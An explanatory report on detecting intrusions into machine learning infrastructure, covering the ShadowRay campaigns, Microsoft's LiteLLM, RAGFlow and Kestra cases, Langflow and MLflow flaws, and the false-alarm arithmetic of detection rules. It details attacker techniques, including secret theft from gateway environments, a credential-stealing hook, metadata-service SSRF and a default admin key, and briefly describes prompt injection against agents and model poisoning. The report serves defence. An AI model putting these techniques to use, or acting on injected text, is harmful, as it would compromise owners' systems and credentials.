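# Detecting intrusions into machine learning infrastructure and the reuse of compromised machines

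## What is machine learning infrastructure, and what counts as detecting an intrusion into it?

Machine learning infrastructure is the software and hardware that organisations use to train, store and run AI models and connect them to other systems. Intrusion detection means using the records that computers keep of their activity to notice that someone has got into a system without permission. If nobody notices an intrusion, the same attacker or others can later use the machine and any passwords or keys on it.

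NIST, the US standards institute, published its general reference on intrusion detection, *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, in 2007, before nearly all the software that AI developers now depend on existed. It circulated a revision in 2012 but never finished it, and later retired the draft because the comments it had received no longer fitted current technologies or threats.

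### The path of one model

Suppose an insurer adapts an open language model to summarise claims. Its data scientist starts in a Jupyter notebook, a web page for writing code and running it piece by piece. By design, anyone who can open the notebook can run commands on the machine behind it. Notebooks also tend to accumulate passwords. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that a team at IBM staged for clients. In one scenario, a notebook contained the plain-text login for the server that tracked the company's models, and that login was enough to copy them.

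Large training jobs need more than one computer, so the notebook sends the work to a cluster, a group of linked machines. Ray, an open-source framework, divides Python programs among the machines. Kubeflow runs training as a chain of steps on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. An intruder here gains the training data, the code and the graphics processors, the expensive chips that do the arithmetic of training. When attackers first exploited Ray, its interface for submitting jobs had no authorisation check, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) records that Ray's vendor disputes that this is a vulnerability, on the grounds that Ray should run only inside a strictly controlled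 network.

Each training run produces files, and the most valuable hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The files go into artifact storage, and a model registry such as MLflow tracks the versions good enough to use. An intruder can steal a model here or swap it for another. Hawkins did both on Amazon's and Microsoft's training platforms. The replacement file contained added code that ran once the platform deployed the model.

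Model-serving software, such as Ollama, vLLM or Triton, then loads the weights and answers requests. Every question and answer passes through it, so an intruder in this software can read customers' data, copy the weights, or use the graphics processors for other work.

The insurer probably also uses commercial models, through an AI gateway such as LiteLLM that sits between its applications and the model providers. The gateway forwards requests and holds the keys they are billed to. According to Microsoft (2026), such a server may store or fetch provider keys, its own master key, the "virtual" keys it issues to users, database logins and routing settings. In a LiteLLM compromise that Microsoft investigated, the intruder's first observed step was to read such secrets from the running gateway.

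Red Canary, which sells monitoring, recommends gateways in *Threats to AI infrastructure* because they put the records of all requests in one place. Microsoft, which also sells security products, advises guarding them like an organisation's most sensitive stores of secrets, because the keys are in one place too. A gateway's records therefore matter most when an intruder may control the machine that writes them.

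A workflow tool, such as Langflow, Kestra or n8n, connects the model to data and code. For example, it might fetch each new claim, pass it to the model and file the summary. Because the tool is built to run tasks, an intruder who can define a workflow can run commands without finding another flaw. The tool also needs logins for the systems it connects.

Machine learning infrastructure also includes tool servers, which AI agents use to take actions as well as produce text. Agents call these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for giving models access to tools such as file search or a code repository. The credentials for these tools often grant more access than the task requires. Red Canary describes an attack through GitHub's MCP connection in which one access token gave access to both public and private repositories, so text planted in a public place could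 lead an agent to private data.

### What the layers run on

Most of these programs run in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from others on the same machine. This separation is weaker than that between two computers, because all the containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and hardware. Some owners weaken it further by giving a container access to the container software's control channel, through which a program can inspect its neighbours' settings and any passwords in them. Registries, the stores from which containers start, can also be exposed. In a study that MITRE includes, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private container registries open to the internet. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write as well as read, and the researchers counted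 more than 1,000 different AI models inside.

Kubernetes assigns each container to a machine, restarts containers that fail and supplies them with secrets such as passwords. An intruder who obtains a powerful Kubernetes account can start containers across the whole cluster. Kubernetes normally replaces a container with a clean copy, which may remove an intruder's files and the evidence of the intrusion.

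A system call is a request from a program to the kernel. A program needs one to do anything beyond calculation, such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to the network. Defenders like to monitor system calls because even a program with an innocent name needs them to read a password file.

Machines in a rented cloud have their own identities. The owner gives a machine a role that grants permissions, such as reading the storage that holds training data. Programs on the machine act under that role using temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address they reach from inside the machine, so developers don't have to write passwords into code. But an intruder who runs code on a training machine, or tricks a program there into fetching that address, can often get the same credentials and use them elsewhere until they expire.

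### Attacks on the machine and attacks on the answer

An intrusion into machine learning infrastructure begins when an attacker runs code, takes files or credentials, or uses hardware without permission. Much writing on AI security is about attacks on the model instead. In a jailbreak, for example, a user words a prompt so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse, while the servers run normally. Red Hat, the software company, surveys other attacks on models: poisoning them with training examples that teach errors, planting hidden triggers, cloning a model by querying it many times, and probing it for private training data. An attacker can poison a model without entering the victim's machines by adding bad examples to a public dataset.

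Attacks on models and intrusions into infrastructure can overlap. Red Hat points out that an attacker can also poison data by breaking into the system that stores it, which is an infrastructure intrusion even though the damage shows up in the model's answers. Prompt injection, which means planting text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction, is harder to classify. A model that can only produce text will give a bad answer, but an agent with tools may run commands or send out credentials, so Red Canary treats prompt injection as an increasingly common means of entry.

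### From record to response

Detection starts with telemetry, the records that a system produces about its own activity, such as program starts, file accesses and network connections. A rule or a statistical model checks these records and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst then investigates, or software automatically stops the program or disconnects the machine from the network. This process can fail at the first step if the system doesn't record the relevant activity. Hawkins advises owners of MLflow servers to switch on extra logging at start-up, because a search for stolen models is useless if the server never recorded the downloads.

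Hawkins then proposes searches for MLflow that use two ways of identifying suspicious activity. One search uses signature matching, which compares records with known marks of an attack. It looks in the server's log for the name of the tool used in the staged attacks. A match is strong evidence, but the search would miss an intruder who used a different tool. The other searches look for requests that list model versions or download their files. They can catch theft by any tool, but they also flag every colleague who downloads a model for a legitimate reason. For Amazon's SageMaker platform, Hawkins narrows the search to a sequence in which one identity at one network address lists the models, requests details of a model and fetches files from storage, all within 24 hours. A data scientist might still do all of this in the course of ordinary work.

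Rules of this sort check behaviour against a pattern that a person wrote in advance. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* describes anomaly detection as flagging departures from a model of good traffic. This can reveal an attack that nobody has described before, but InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* notes that the results depend on the statistical definition of normal. Normal is hard to define on a training cluster, because experiments start at odd hours, download unfamiliar packages and run the processors at full load for days. Red Canary finds the same difficulty with AI agents, whose behaviour varies by design, and recommends combining several weak signals before trusting an alarm. For example, an agent program that starts a command shell may be doing its job, but it is worth investigating if it then opens a folder of cloud credentials.

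The detection rate is the share of intrusions that raise an alert: intrusions caught, divided by intrusions caught plus intrusions missed. A false alarm is an alert on legitimate activity. NIST (2003) measures false alarms as a rate in a given environment over a given period, and the environment matters, since a rule that stays quiet on a web server may go off all day on a training cluster. (On a decoy server, which exists only to attract attackers, false alarms hardly arise, because nobody has honest business there.)

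Even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a cluster starts a million programs a day and an intruder starts ten of them. A rule that flags 90% of the intruder's programs and 0.1% of the legitimate ones would produce nine true alerts and about a thousand false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine.

The detection rate can't be calculated on a live system because nobody knows how many intrusions were missed. Quoted rates therefore usually come from staged attacks and describe performance on the attacks the testers chose. NIST noted in 2003 that, for methods that do not rely on signatures, testers have to work out which of all known attacks the method could catch and then decide how much each kind of attack matters.

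Dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery, measures the speed of detection, which neither figure reflects. An alert after three weeks counts as a detection, but by then the intruder has had three weeks to copy keys.

### The stages of an intrusion, and two catalogues

Intrusions tend to pass through the same stages, though an intruder may skip or repeat some. The intruder gets in through a flaw, an open interface or a stolen password, runs their own code on the machine, and steals credentials for other systems. They then establish persistence by making a change that preserves their access through a restart or a partial clean-up. They may then move to other machines, and MITRE lists model registries, notebooks and training pipelines among the likely targets. In the last stage, intruders profit from their access. Some mine cryptocurrency on the victim's processors,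 while others use stolen keys to run commercial models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig estimated that running a single Claude 2.x model this way could, in the worst case, cost the victim $46,000 a day.

MITRE ATT&CK is the standard catalogue of what intruders do. It groups techniques by tactic, which MITRE defines as the goal behind an action, such as credential access. The October 2026 version contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also includes 1,770 analytics, which are concrete methods for finding a technique in telemetry, and 106 data components, which are the kinds of record those methods need.

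ATLAS is the companion catalogue to ATT&CK for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a separate catalogue is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 edition, 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers any degree of access to a model, including an ordinary user's, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on the model itself. ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Trend Micro's case study of open registries is an exercise because the researchers showed that theft was possible but did not show that it had happened.

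The ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues no longer match exactly. In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Defense Impairment covers breaking the tools that defenders rely on. In July, ATLAS still had Defense Evasion, which it defined as avoiding security software that uses AI. Hiding a mining program from ordinary monitoring on a training cluster therefore fits ATT&CK's definition of Stealth but not ATLAS's definition of Defense Evasion.

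Both catalogues contain ShadowRay, a series of attacks on exposed Ray clusters between September 2023 and March 2024.

| Stage | ATT&CK entry | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exploitation of Ray servers open to the internet | Scans for Ray dashboards, then use of the unprotected job interface |
| Execution | Encoded Python code and remote command shells | Arbitrary code submitted as a Ray job |
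| Credential theft | The machine's password hashes | SSH keys, cloud keys, Kubernetes secrets, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe |
| Persistence | A technique for altering shell settings, though the note beside it mentions only running commands | Remote shells, which can keep access open |
| Movement | None | Possible use of Hugging Face tokens to replace the victim's models |
| Profit | Mining on graphics processors | Mining, and possible draining of paid accounts |

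The ATT&CK column mostly lists traces on the machine, which a monitoring rule can check for. The ATLAS column gives more detail about what the machine held, and so about which keys an owner would have to replace. It also mixes observation with inference, since researchers found the tokens and the miners but only inferred that an attacker could have replaced the models.

The observations behind both entries come from Oligo Security, a company that sells runtime detection, so the entries are not independent confirmations. Every line of the MITRE entry in ATT&CK cites the same reference. The seven months cover the whole campaign rather than the stay on any one cluster, so they do not measure dwell time. The campaign could run that long partly because of a dispute with Ray's vendor over whether the missing authorisation check was a flaw. Security scans did not include it while the dispute was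 unresolved, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a MITRE research centre. In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), both of Oligo, reported a new worldwide campaign that exploited the same missing check.

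## How do intruders get in, and what do they do next?

As in ShadowRay, intruders got in through exposed services on three systems that Microsoft described in August 2026. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, use telemetry to reconstruct what happened on each. The three were a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra workflow server and a system running RAGFlow, which searches an organisation's documents for passages that a model can use in its answers.

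Microsoft does not name the owners or say how long the intruders stayed. In all three cases it has "high confidence" that the intruder "likely" came in through the exposed application, but it is much less certain about some of the flaws involved.

### The LiteLLM gateway

The first flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in LiteLLM's function for testing a connection to an MCP tool server. The test request includes the command that starts the tool server, and LiteLLM runs that command on the gateway's own machine, so anyone with a valid gateway key could run their own commands there. The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, was in Starlette, a library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. Starlette did not properly check the Host header, which names the site a request is meant for, so a request with a malformed header could get past the gateway's check for a key.

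Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated attack tests, combined the two flaws. Their *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that an outsider with no key could then run commands on the gateway. The combination works on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 when they run with Starlette 1.0.0 or older. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that Starlette 1.0.1 corrects the problem by checking the header against the internet standards that define it.

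An attacker needed a key to exploit the LiteLLM flaw alone, so an owner could easily underrate the danger and put off the update. That flaw became public on 20 April 2026, and the fix followed on 8 May. The Starlette flaw became public on 26 May, and on 1 June Horizon3.ai confirmed that attackers could combine the two, which removed the need for a key. The severity score was 8.7 out of 10 for the LiteLLM flaw alone and 10 for the pair. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, Open Source For You reported.

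Microsoft says the break-in it investigated is consistent with this pair of flaws. It has high confidence that the intruder entered through the exposed gateway, but does not claim to have established which flaws the intruder used.

The earliest trace was in the process lineage, which showed the gateway's own process starting command shells and Python programs. A gateway doesn't normally need to do this. These programs read the gateway's environment (the settings a process receives when it starts), picked out values whose names suggested keys, tokens or passwords, and sent them to the attacker's server. If the first download tool was missing or blocked, the script could fall back on two others, so a single theft could leave several kinds of outbound connection in the records.

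Next, the intruder downloaded a program into a temporary directory, gave it the name of the Python interpreter and started it with arguments that resembled those of a Linux service. The name would look ordinary in a list of running programs, but the location would look unusual because the real interpreter isn't stored in a temporary directory. A second script could fetch a program another way if the first download failed.

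The downloaded program then checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password, which network ports were open, and whether other miners or remote-access tools were running. To prepare for mining, the intruder loaded a kernel module that allows changes to low-level processor settings, a common way to speed up the mining program XMRig. Microsoft considers this unusual enough on a production server to be worth searching for. The intruder also rewrote the machine's list of scheduled tasks to delete any entries belonging to other miners. This command runs whether or not such entries exist, so it is evidence that the attacker expected other miners, but not that the machine had been compromised before.

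The environment had also contained the address and login of the gateway's database, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A short Python program used them to copy two tables and sent the contents out in small encoded pieces. One table held the models' settings, which could include the provider keys, and the other held the gateway's virtual keys. This left a record on the machine of Python loading a database library and connecting to the database. The database's own log would be less useful, because the login was valid and came from the gateway as usual.

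Finally, the intruder added an SSH key, which allows remote login without a password, to a service account. They also created scheduled tasks, hid programs in temporary files with names like those of system services, and marked directories as unchangeable so that a clean-up would fail to delete them. The program regularly connected to a callback address, which let the intruder know it was still running. By this point, defenders would have needed to replace the stolen provider keys as well as remove the miner and the intruder's other means of access.

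### The RAGFlow server

The RAGFlow intrusion began with a probe. The attacker got the server to fetch a web address belonging to Burp Collaborator, a testing service that records incoming connections. This confirmed that the server would make requests on an outsider's behalf. The probe started no new program, so the only trace was an outbound connection by RAGFlow itself. The attacker ran code in the same service several days later. An owner who had noticed the odd connection could have taken the server off the internet in that time.

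Microsoft has low confidence about "which specific vulnerability, if any" made the code execution possible. It lists four published candidates. Two involve RAGFlow's templates for prompts and agents, one lets an attacker overwrite files, and one bypasses the restrictions on code that users submit. Some require a login, which the attacker might have obtained through a separate weakness in how RAGFlow handles accounts. The vulnerable code for all the candidates runs inside one RAGFlow process, and Microsoft could not tell from the machine's telemetry which part of that process the attacker had used. The owner of such a server can't assume that fixing any single flaw will prevent this kind of intrusion.

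Once inside, the attacker's scripts found the RAGFlow installation, wrote a hidden file into it, and changed the start-up code so that RAGFlow loaded the file whenever it started. The file contained a hook, which is code that attaches to an existing function and runs each time the function does. This hook was attached to the function that saves a customer's model settings. When a user entered a new provider key, the hook copied the key, the provider's name, the model and the related web address, and sent them to the attacker. It suppressed its own errors, so the settings page kept working even if the theft failed.

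The installation left encoded Python scripts in a temporary directory, a hidden file and an altered start-up file among the application's files, and a small marker file recording that it had finished. The hook then ran as part of RAGFlow, without a separate process, and the only further sign was an outbound connection when somebody configured a model.

The hook captured keys entered after it was installed, so an owner who cancelled a stolen key and entered its replacement on the same server would have given the attacker the new key too. Microsoft says the hook could survive a service restart as long as the altered files remained, so replacing the container with a clean copy would normally have removed it. The intruder also wrote an SSH key inside the container. Whether that key would have outlasted the container depended on how the owner had set the container up. Microsoft found no miner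 and no interactive shell.

### The Kestra workflow server

Microsoft says with high confidence that the Kestra intruder likely got in through CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets an outsider bypass the login. The summary table in Microsoft's post is more cautious, listing the flaw only as "relevant public vulnerability context" for an attack on the exposed server. However the intruder got in, they submitted a malicious workflow, which was enough to make Kestra's worker process, which carries out tasks, start a shell.

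Two shell sessions began close together, and the first did little more than start up. In the second, the intruder used the Docker socket, the container software's control channel, which the owner had made available inside Kestra's container. Through it they listed the other containers and read their environment settings, where owners often put cloud keys and database passwords. The intruder could do this even if those containers had no flaws and no connection to the internet.

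The intruder then downloaded XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, from a public release page, unpacked it, renamed it and left it running in the background. The new name might defeat a rule that looks for "xmrig", but it did not hide the sequence of events: a workflow started a shell, the shell fetched an archive, and a program from that archive connected to a mining pool, a server that shares out mining work and pays for the results.

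In a later workflow, the attacker fetched a script from the internet and ran it without saving it as a file. The script collected data from the machine and stored the results in Kestra's key-value store, where workflows normally keep small amounts of data. This left fewer suspicious files, and someone with access to Kestra could have read the results there. An investigator therefore has to examine the workflow definitions and stored values as well as the disk.

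### Three kinds of open door

Other flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 resemble those in the Microsoft cases. The simplest are interfaces with no access checks. One such gap is CVE-2026-2652 in the model registry MLflow. The security company CrowdSec started watching for attacks on it on 24 June, recorded the first on 20 July, and went on to count 129 attacking addresses. CrowdSec attributes the gap to MLflow adding interfaces faster than access control. MCP tool servers have a similar problem. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out that the protocol doesn't require authentication because developers generally intend the servers for a single machine or a trusted network. If an owner puts one on the internet, strangers can list its tools and may be able to use them.

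Server-side request forgery is a less direct method, in which the attacker makes a server send a web request to an address the attacker chooses. Because the request comes from inside the victim's network, it can reach systems that the attacker can't, including the cloud metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials. The request RAGFlow sent to an outsider's address looked like a test for this weakness.

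MLflow had a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-64849. The program can notify other systems when its registry changes, and it has a function for testing these notifications. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server offered this function without authentication and returned the other system's reply to the caller. MLflow's developers had added a protection against forged requests in version 3.10.0, but according to *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, it checked only the original address, so the server would still follow a redirect from there to an internal one. watchTowr, a company that monitors exposed systems, says attackers used the flaw to obtain cloud credentials from the metadata service. An attack of this kind need not start any program on the MLflow machine. Version 3.15.0 fixes the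 flaw.

LMDeploy, a program for serving language models and models that interpret images, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-33626. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the program's image-loading function fetched any address without checking whether the address was internal. Fetching images is a normal part of serving a model that interprets them, so an owner can't simply switch the function off.

The third kind of flaw lets outsiders run code directly, and Langflow has had many. Before 2026, attackers were known to have exploited one Langflow flaw. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, had listed 11 more by mid-August. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws and runs deliberately vulnerable Langflow instances as decoys. These decoys recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws, but that count doesn't show how many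 organisations were harmed.

Langflow runs code that users assemble into workflows, and it lets owners publish a workflow for anyone to try. A visitor could ask the server to build a public workflow without logging in, but in CVE-2026-33017 the server also accepted a workflow definition from the visitor and ran any Python code in it. In CVE-2026-0768, the component that validates custom code ran code from strangers while checking it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns of another flaw, CVE-2026-9198, which gave outsiders full control of default installations.

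### From disclosure to attack

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour record of the first of these Langflow flaws. The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Within hours, Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow decoys with several cloud providers. The first attack on them came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. No exploit code was public yet, but the advisory gave enough detail to build an attack, since it named the vulnerable interface and explained how code got into it.

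The first four addresses only checked that the flaw worked. They all sent the same harmless command, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind them. Attackers with their own scripts followed. They listed files, read the machine's list of accounts and tried to download a second program. At 20:55, just under 25 hours after the advisory, one of them copied the environment settings, then searched for configuration files and databases. Sysdig saw six attacking addresses in 48 hours. The last two sent stolen data to the same server, so only two operators may have been behind all six.

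Decoys record only attacks on themselves, so someone may have attacked a real Langflow server before the first hit on Sysdig's decoys. The gap before the first attack was therefore at most 20 hours, much shorter than the 20 days or so that Sysdig gives as the median time for an organisation to install a fix.

Sysdig sees the episode as part of a general trend, citing the Zero Day Clock project's finding that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Not all the AI flaws of 2026 fit this trend. CVE-2026-0768 became public on 9 January, but GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the first known exploitation to 29 August. VulnCheck's decoys had recorded more than 360 attempts by the following Monday, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hackers Target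 Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* that the attackers looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys, Langflow's own secret key and ways to log in over SSH. VulnCheck knew of no public exploit code for this flaw either.

The reported gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks also depends on the starting date. News reports said that attacks on the MLflow flaw began "within hours", counting from 17 August, when the flaw received its catalogue number, but Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) gives 2 August as the date of disclosure. For LMDeploy, Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) puts the gap at 12 hours.

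| Flaw | Public from (2026) | Time to first known attack | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | 21 April | About 12 hours | Sysdig |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March | About 20 hours | Sysdig, on decoys |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | 2 August | About 15 days | watchTowr |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | 9 January | About 33 weeks | VulnCheck, on decoys |

Four flaws are too few for a reliable average, and companies are more likely to write up a fast attack than a slow one. But the table suggests that owners have to prepare for both. Even a fix applied on the first day may be too late, and attackers may still exploit a flaw that has gone unused for months.

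### How many servers are exposed?

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a company that sells private network connections, counted 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. About 735 of them (2%) had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before the web server answers.

Some of the other 98% may still have been protected from takeover, because an application without this kind of gate can show its own login page or demand a key when someone tries to use a particular function. The count is better evidence that owners put AI services on the internet without an outer layer of protection than that anyone could control 36,000 of them. Mysterium also sells a product for protecting connections, so it has an interest in a large number.

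A more direct test is to try the service. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to exposed Ollama servers that had a model connected. A reply shows that a stranger can run the model on the owner's processors, but not that they can run other code. Intruder also found over 90 instances, some of them in government and finance, that exposed chatbots and their prompts and workflows to outsiders.

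A server that requires a key is also open to intruders if the key is publicly known. LiteLLM's documentation contains an example administrator key, and some owners never changed it. The cloud security company Wiz tried it on 3,074 exposed gateways, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). A survey that checked only whether a login was required would have counted these gateways as protected. Installing the latest version would not help them, because an intruder with the administrator's key doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

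### What the cases have in common

Microsoft concludes that the intruders in its three cases consistently sought credentials, lasting access and money from the victim's processors. Its findings support the first of these best, since all three intruders went after credentials. Each took the ones that were easiest to reach in the software. On the gateway, these were the keys already in memory and in the database; on RAGFlow, the keys that users had not yet entered; and on Kestra, the secrets of neighbouring containers.

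Mining appeared in two of the three cases. Persistence varied even more. The LiteLLM intruder left several ways to get back in, and the RAGFlow intruder altered the application. For Kestra, Microsoft lists a miner that kept running after its shell closed and a script that collected data. It isn't clear that either would survive a restart, but an intruder could still have returned through the login flaw.

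VulnCheck's decoys recorded a similar division. One attacker broke into a Langflow decoy on 20 May, installed remote-access tools and ran a program to steal credentials ten days later. Another got in on 22 April but did not start mining until 29 May, and in late June began using the same machine to look for further targets. In both cases, the owner of a real server would have had more than a week between the break-in and the main theft or abuse.

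It is unclear whether the same people were behind Microsoft's three cases. Microsoft lists one network address that scanned several of the targeted systems, but it names no attacker, and unrelated groups can share scanning services. Several of the scripts had neat error handling and explanatory comments like those AI coding tools produce, but Microsoft draws no conclusion from this about who or what wrote them.

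The most important difference for detection is where the malicious code ran. In the LiteLLM and Kestra cases, an application started a shell it had no ordinary reason to start, or a workflow ran commands its owner had never written. Monitoring new processes can detect both. On RAGFlow, this monitoring could have caught the scripts that installed the hook, but the probe several days earlier and the theft of each new key afterwards didn't require a new process.

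## Why does ordinary security monitoring miss these attacks?

Many of an intruder's actions look normal on machine learning systems because data scientists and their software do the same things every day. A gateway starting a command shell is an exception, since gateways rarely need one. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) describes an intrusion made up almost entirely of ordinary events. Sharma and Sedai, both researchers for Microsoft's cloud security product, reconstructed the intrusion from the telemetry of Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's hosted version of Kubernetes.

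### The 86-second breach

A malicious Python package arrived in an inference container, where a trained model was answering requests. Within 86 seconds, the credentials of the container's cloud identity had left the cluster. The intruder did not exploit a catalogued software flaw or break out of the container. Sharma and Sedai name neither the victim nor the package, and they acknowledge that most breaches still take hours or days, so this speed is not typical.

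The first event was the package installation. On an ordinary web server, this would be worth investigating because containers there normally start with their packages already installed. Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets* generally recommends rebuilding a container that needs an update instead of changing it while it runs. Machine learning teams often let running containers change. Their frameworks download missing packages at start-up, notebooks rebuild their environments, and inference servers update themselves while running. Sharma and Sedai say that thousands of these installations happen each day across production clusters, and that security teams learned long ago to ignore them.

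The attackers next called the metadata service. An inference server may legitimately make this call to get the cloud credentials it needs to fetch model weights from storage. In the telemetry that Sharma and Sedai examined, attackers' calls went to the same address with the same headers as legitimate ones, so a record of the call alone could not reveal the theft.

The credentials then left the cluster over a network connection that Sharma and Sedai do not describe. A container that downloads packages and models makes many outbound connections, so someone would have had to compare the destination with earlier ones to notice anything odd. Sharma and Sedai add that one such container can hold three kinds of credentials: a Kubernetes account, logins for the systems that build and store software, and the cloud identity itself.

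A similar attack became public two weeks after Sharma and Sedai first presented their case. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to the public index of Python packages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that it searched each machine for keys, queried the metadata service and sent what it found to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its product, noticed only because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until an engineer's machine crashed. Trend Micro concluded that nobody would have noticed without the bug. That is a guess about other users, but monitoring did not raise the alarm first on the affected machine.

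The public advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), appeared a little over five hours after the upload. It traces the attack to a publishing token stolen through a compromised copy of the security scanner Trivy. If the thefts took about 86 seconds, the attackers had the keys from most machines that installed the package that morning well before the advisory came out.

### What is normal on these machines

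| Activity | Ordinary reason for it | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages on a running machine | Notebooks and frameworks need missing parts | Their own code on the machine |
| Calling the metadata service | The program reads data or weights from cloud storage | Temporary cloud credentials |
| Running containers with high privileges | The software needs access to graphics processors | Control of the whole machine |
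| Loading large files from public sites | The team starts from an open model | A way to deliver hidden code |
| Running code that users submit | Training jobs and workflows consist of code | Command execution without a software flaw |
| Keeping processors busy for days | Training takes that long | Free cryptocurrency mining |

A container with full privileges has much the same power over its machine as an administrator, so an intruder inside it has no need to escape. Sharma and Sedai say that the architecture of machines with graphics processors requires containers to run this way, though they don't explain why narrower permissions would not work. If they are right, an alert on every privileged container is of little use to the owner of a training cluster, because legitimate containers would trigger it too.

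Researchers have tried to make such alerts more useful by adding context. *JANUS* (2026) presents an experimental detector for Kubernetes that compares what a program does with what its permissions allow. Adding the permission data reduced false alarms by 14.3%, and the detector still found about as many attacks as it did without the data. The gain is modest, and the tests covered only 13 kinds of permission under controlled conditions.

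Sharma and Sedai also found that almost every production pipeline they analysed loaded model files without scanning them, even though some formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. The habit is understandable because malicious files are rare. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 145,000 models from public platforms that detected 41 malicious ones, or about one in 3,500. A team that picked one of those models at random every day would expect to get a malicious one about once every ten years.

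Their remaining figure, that 51% of workload identities were inactive, is weaker evidence. A workload identity is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The figure comes from Microsoft's earlier article on Kubernetes and covers workload identities in general, not just those of AI systems. It also varies a lot between reports. Microsoft gave more than 80% in 2023 and 40% in 2024, with the 2024 figure counting identities unused for at least 90 days. Unused accounts are a risk when nobody is responsible for monitoring them. But the container in the 86-second breach had a working identity with legitimate uses, so the 51% figure does not explain why that theft went unnoticed.

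### Software that runs whatever it receives

Some machine learning products, such as Ray, are designed to run other people's code. According to its *Security* documentation, Ray "doesn't differentiate between a tuning experiment, a rootkit install" and a look through cloud storage. (A rootkit is a program that hides an intruder's presence.) VentureBeat reported that Ray's developer, Anyscale, has called Ray's lack of an authorisation check "an expected behavior and a product feature".

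An intruder can do a lot of damage with the functions that customers use. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) investigates a campaign in which attackers spread through each cluster by using Ray's scheduler to run a job on every machine, much as a data scientist would start a distributed experiment. A monitoring rule that looks for attempts to exploit a flaw, or for one machine breaking into another, would not detect this.

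Workflow tools cause the same difficulty. Microsoft traced a shell to a malicious Kestra workflow, and the worker process that started it also runs legitimate tasks. Such a shell is strong evidence of an intrusion on a server whose owner never uses shell tasks, but on a server that runs hundreds of them a night, an analyst would have to read the commands to tell whether it was malicious.

Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication, which lets an owner restrict who may submit jobs. This would stop outsiders like those in the ShadowRay campaigns, but it would not help Ray detect a harmful job from someone who had stolen a valid token.

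### Why not raise an alert on every installation?

Suppose a company's clusters install 5,000 packages a day, one installation every 100 days is malicious, and a detection rule catches 99% of malicious installations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 100 days the clusters install 500,000 packages, so the rule produces about 5,000 false alerts for every true one. Analysts would have to examine about 50 alerts a day for more than three months to find one attack.

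The general formula, where p is the share of installations that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, is:

share of alerts that are true = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is 1 in 500,000. Raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing, because false alarms (f × (1 − p)) outnumber true alarms (d × p) by about 5,000 to 1. Only a much lower false alarm rate f would help.

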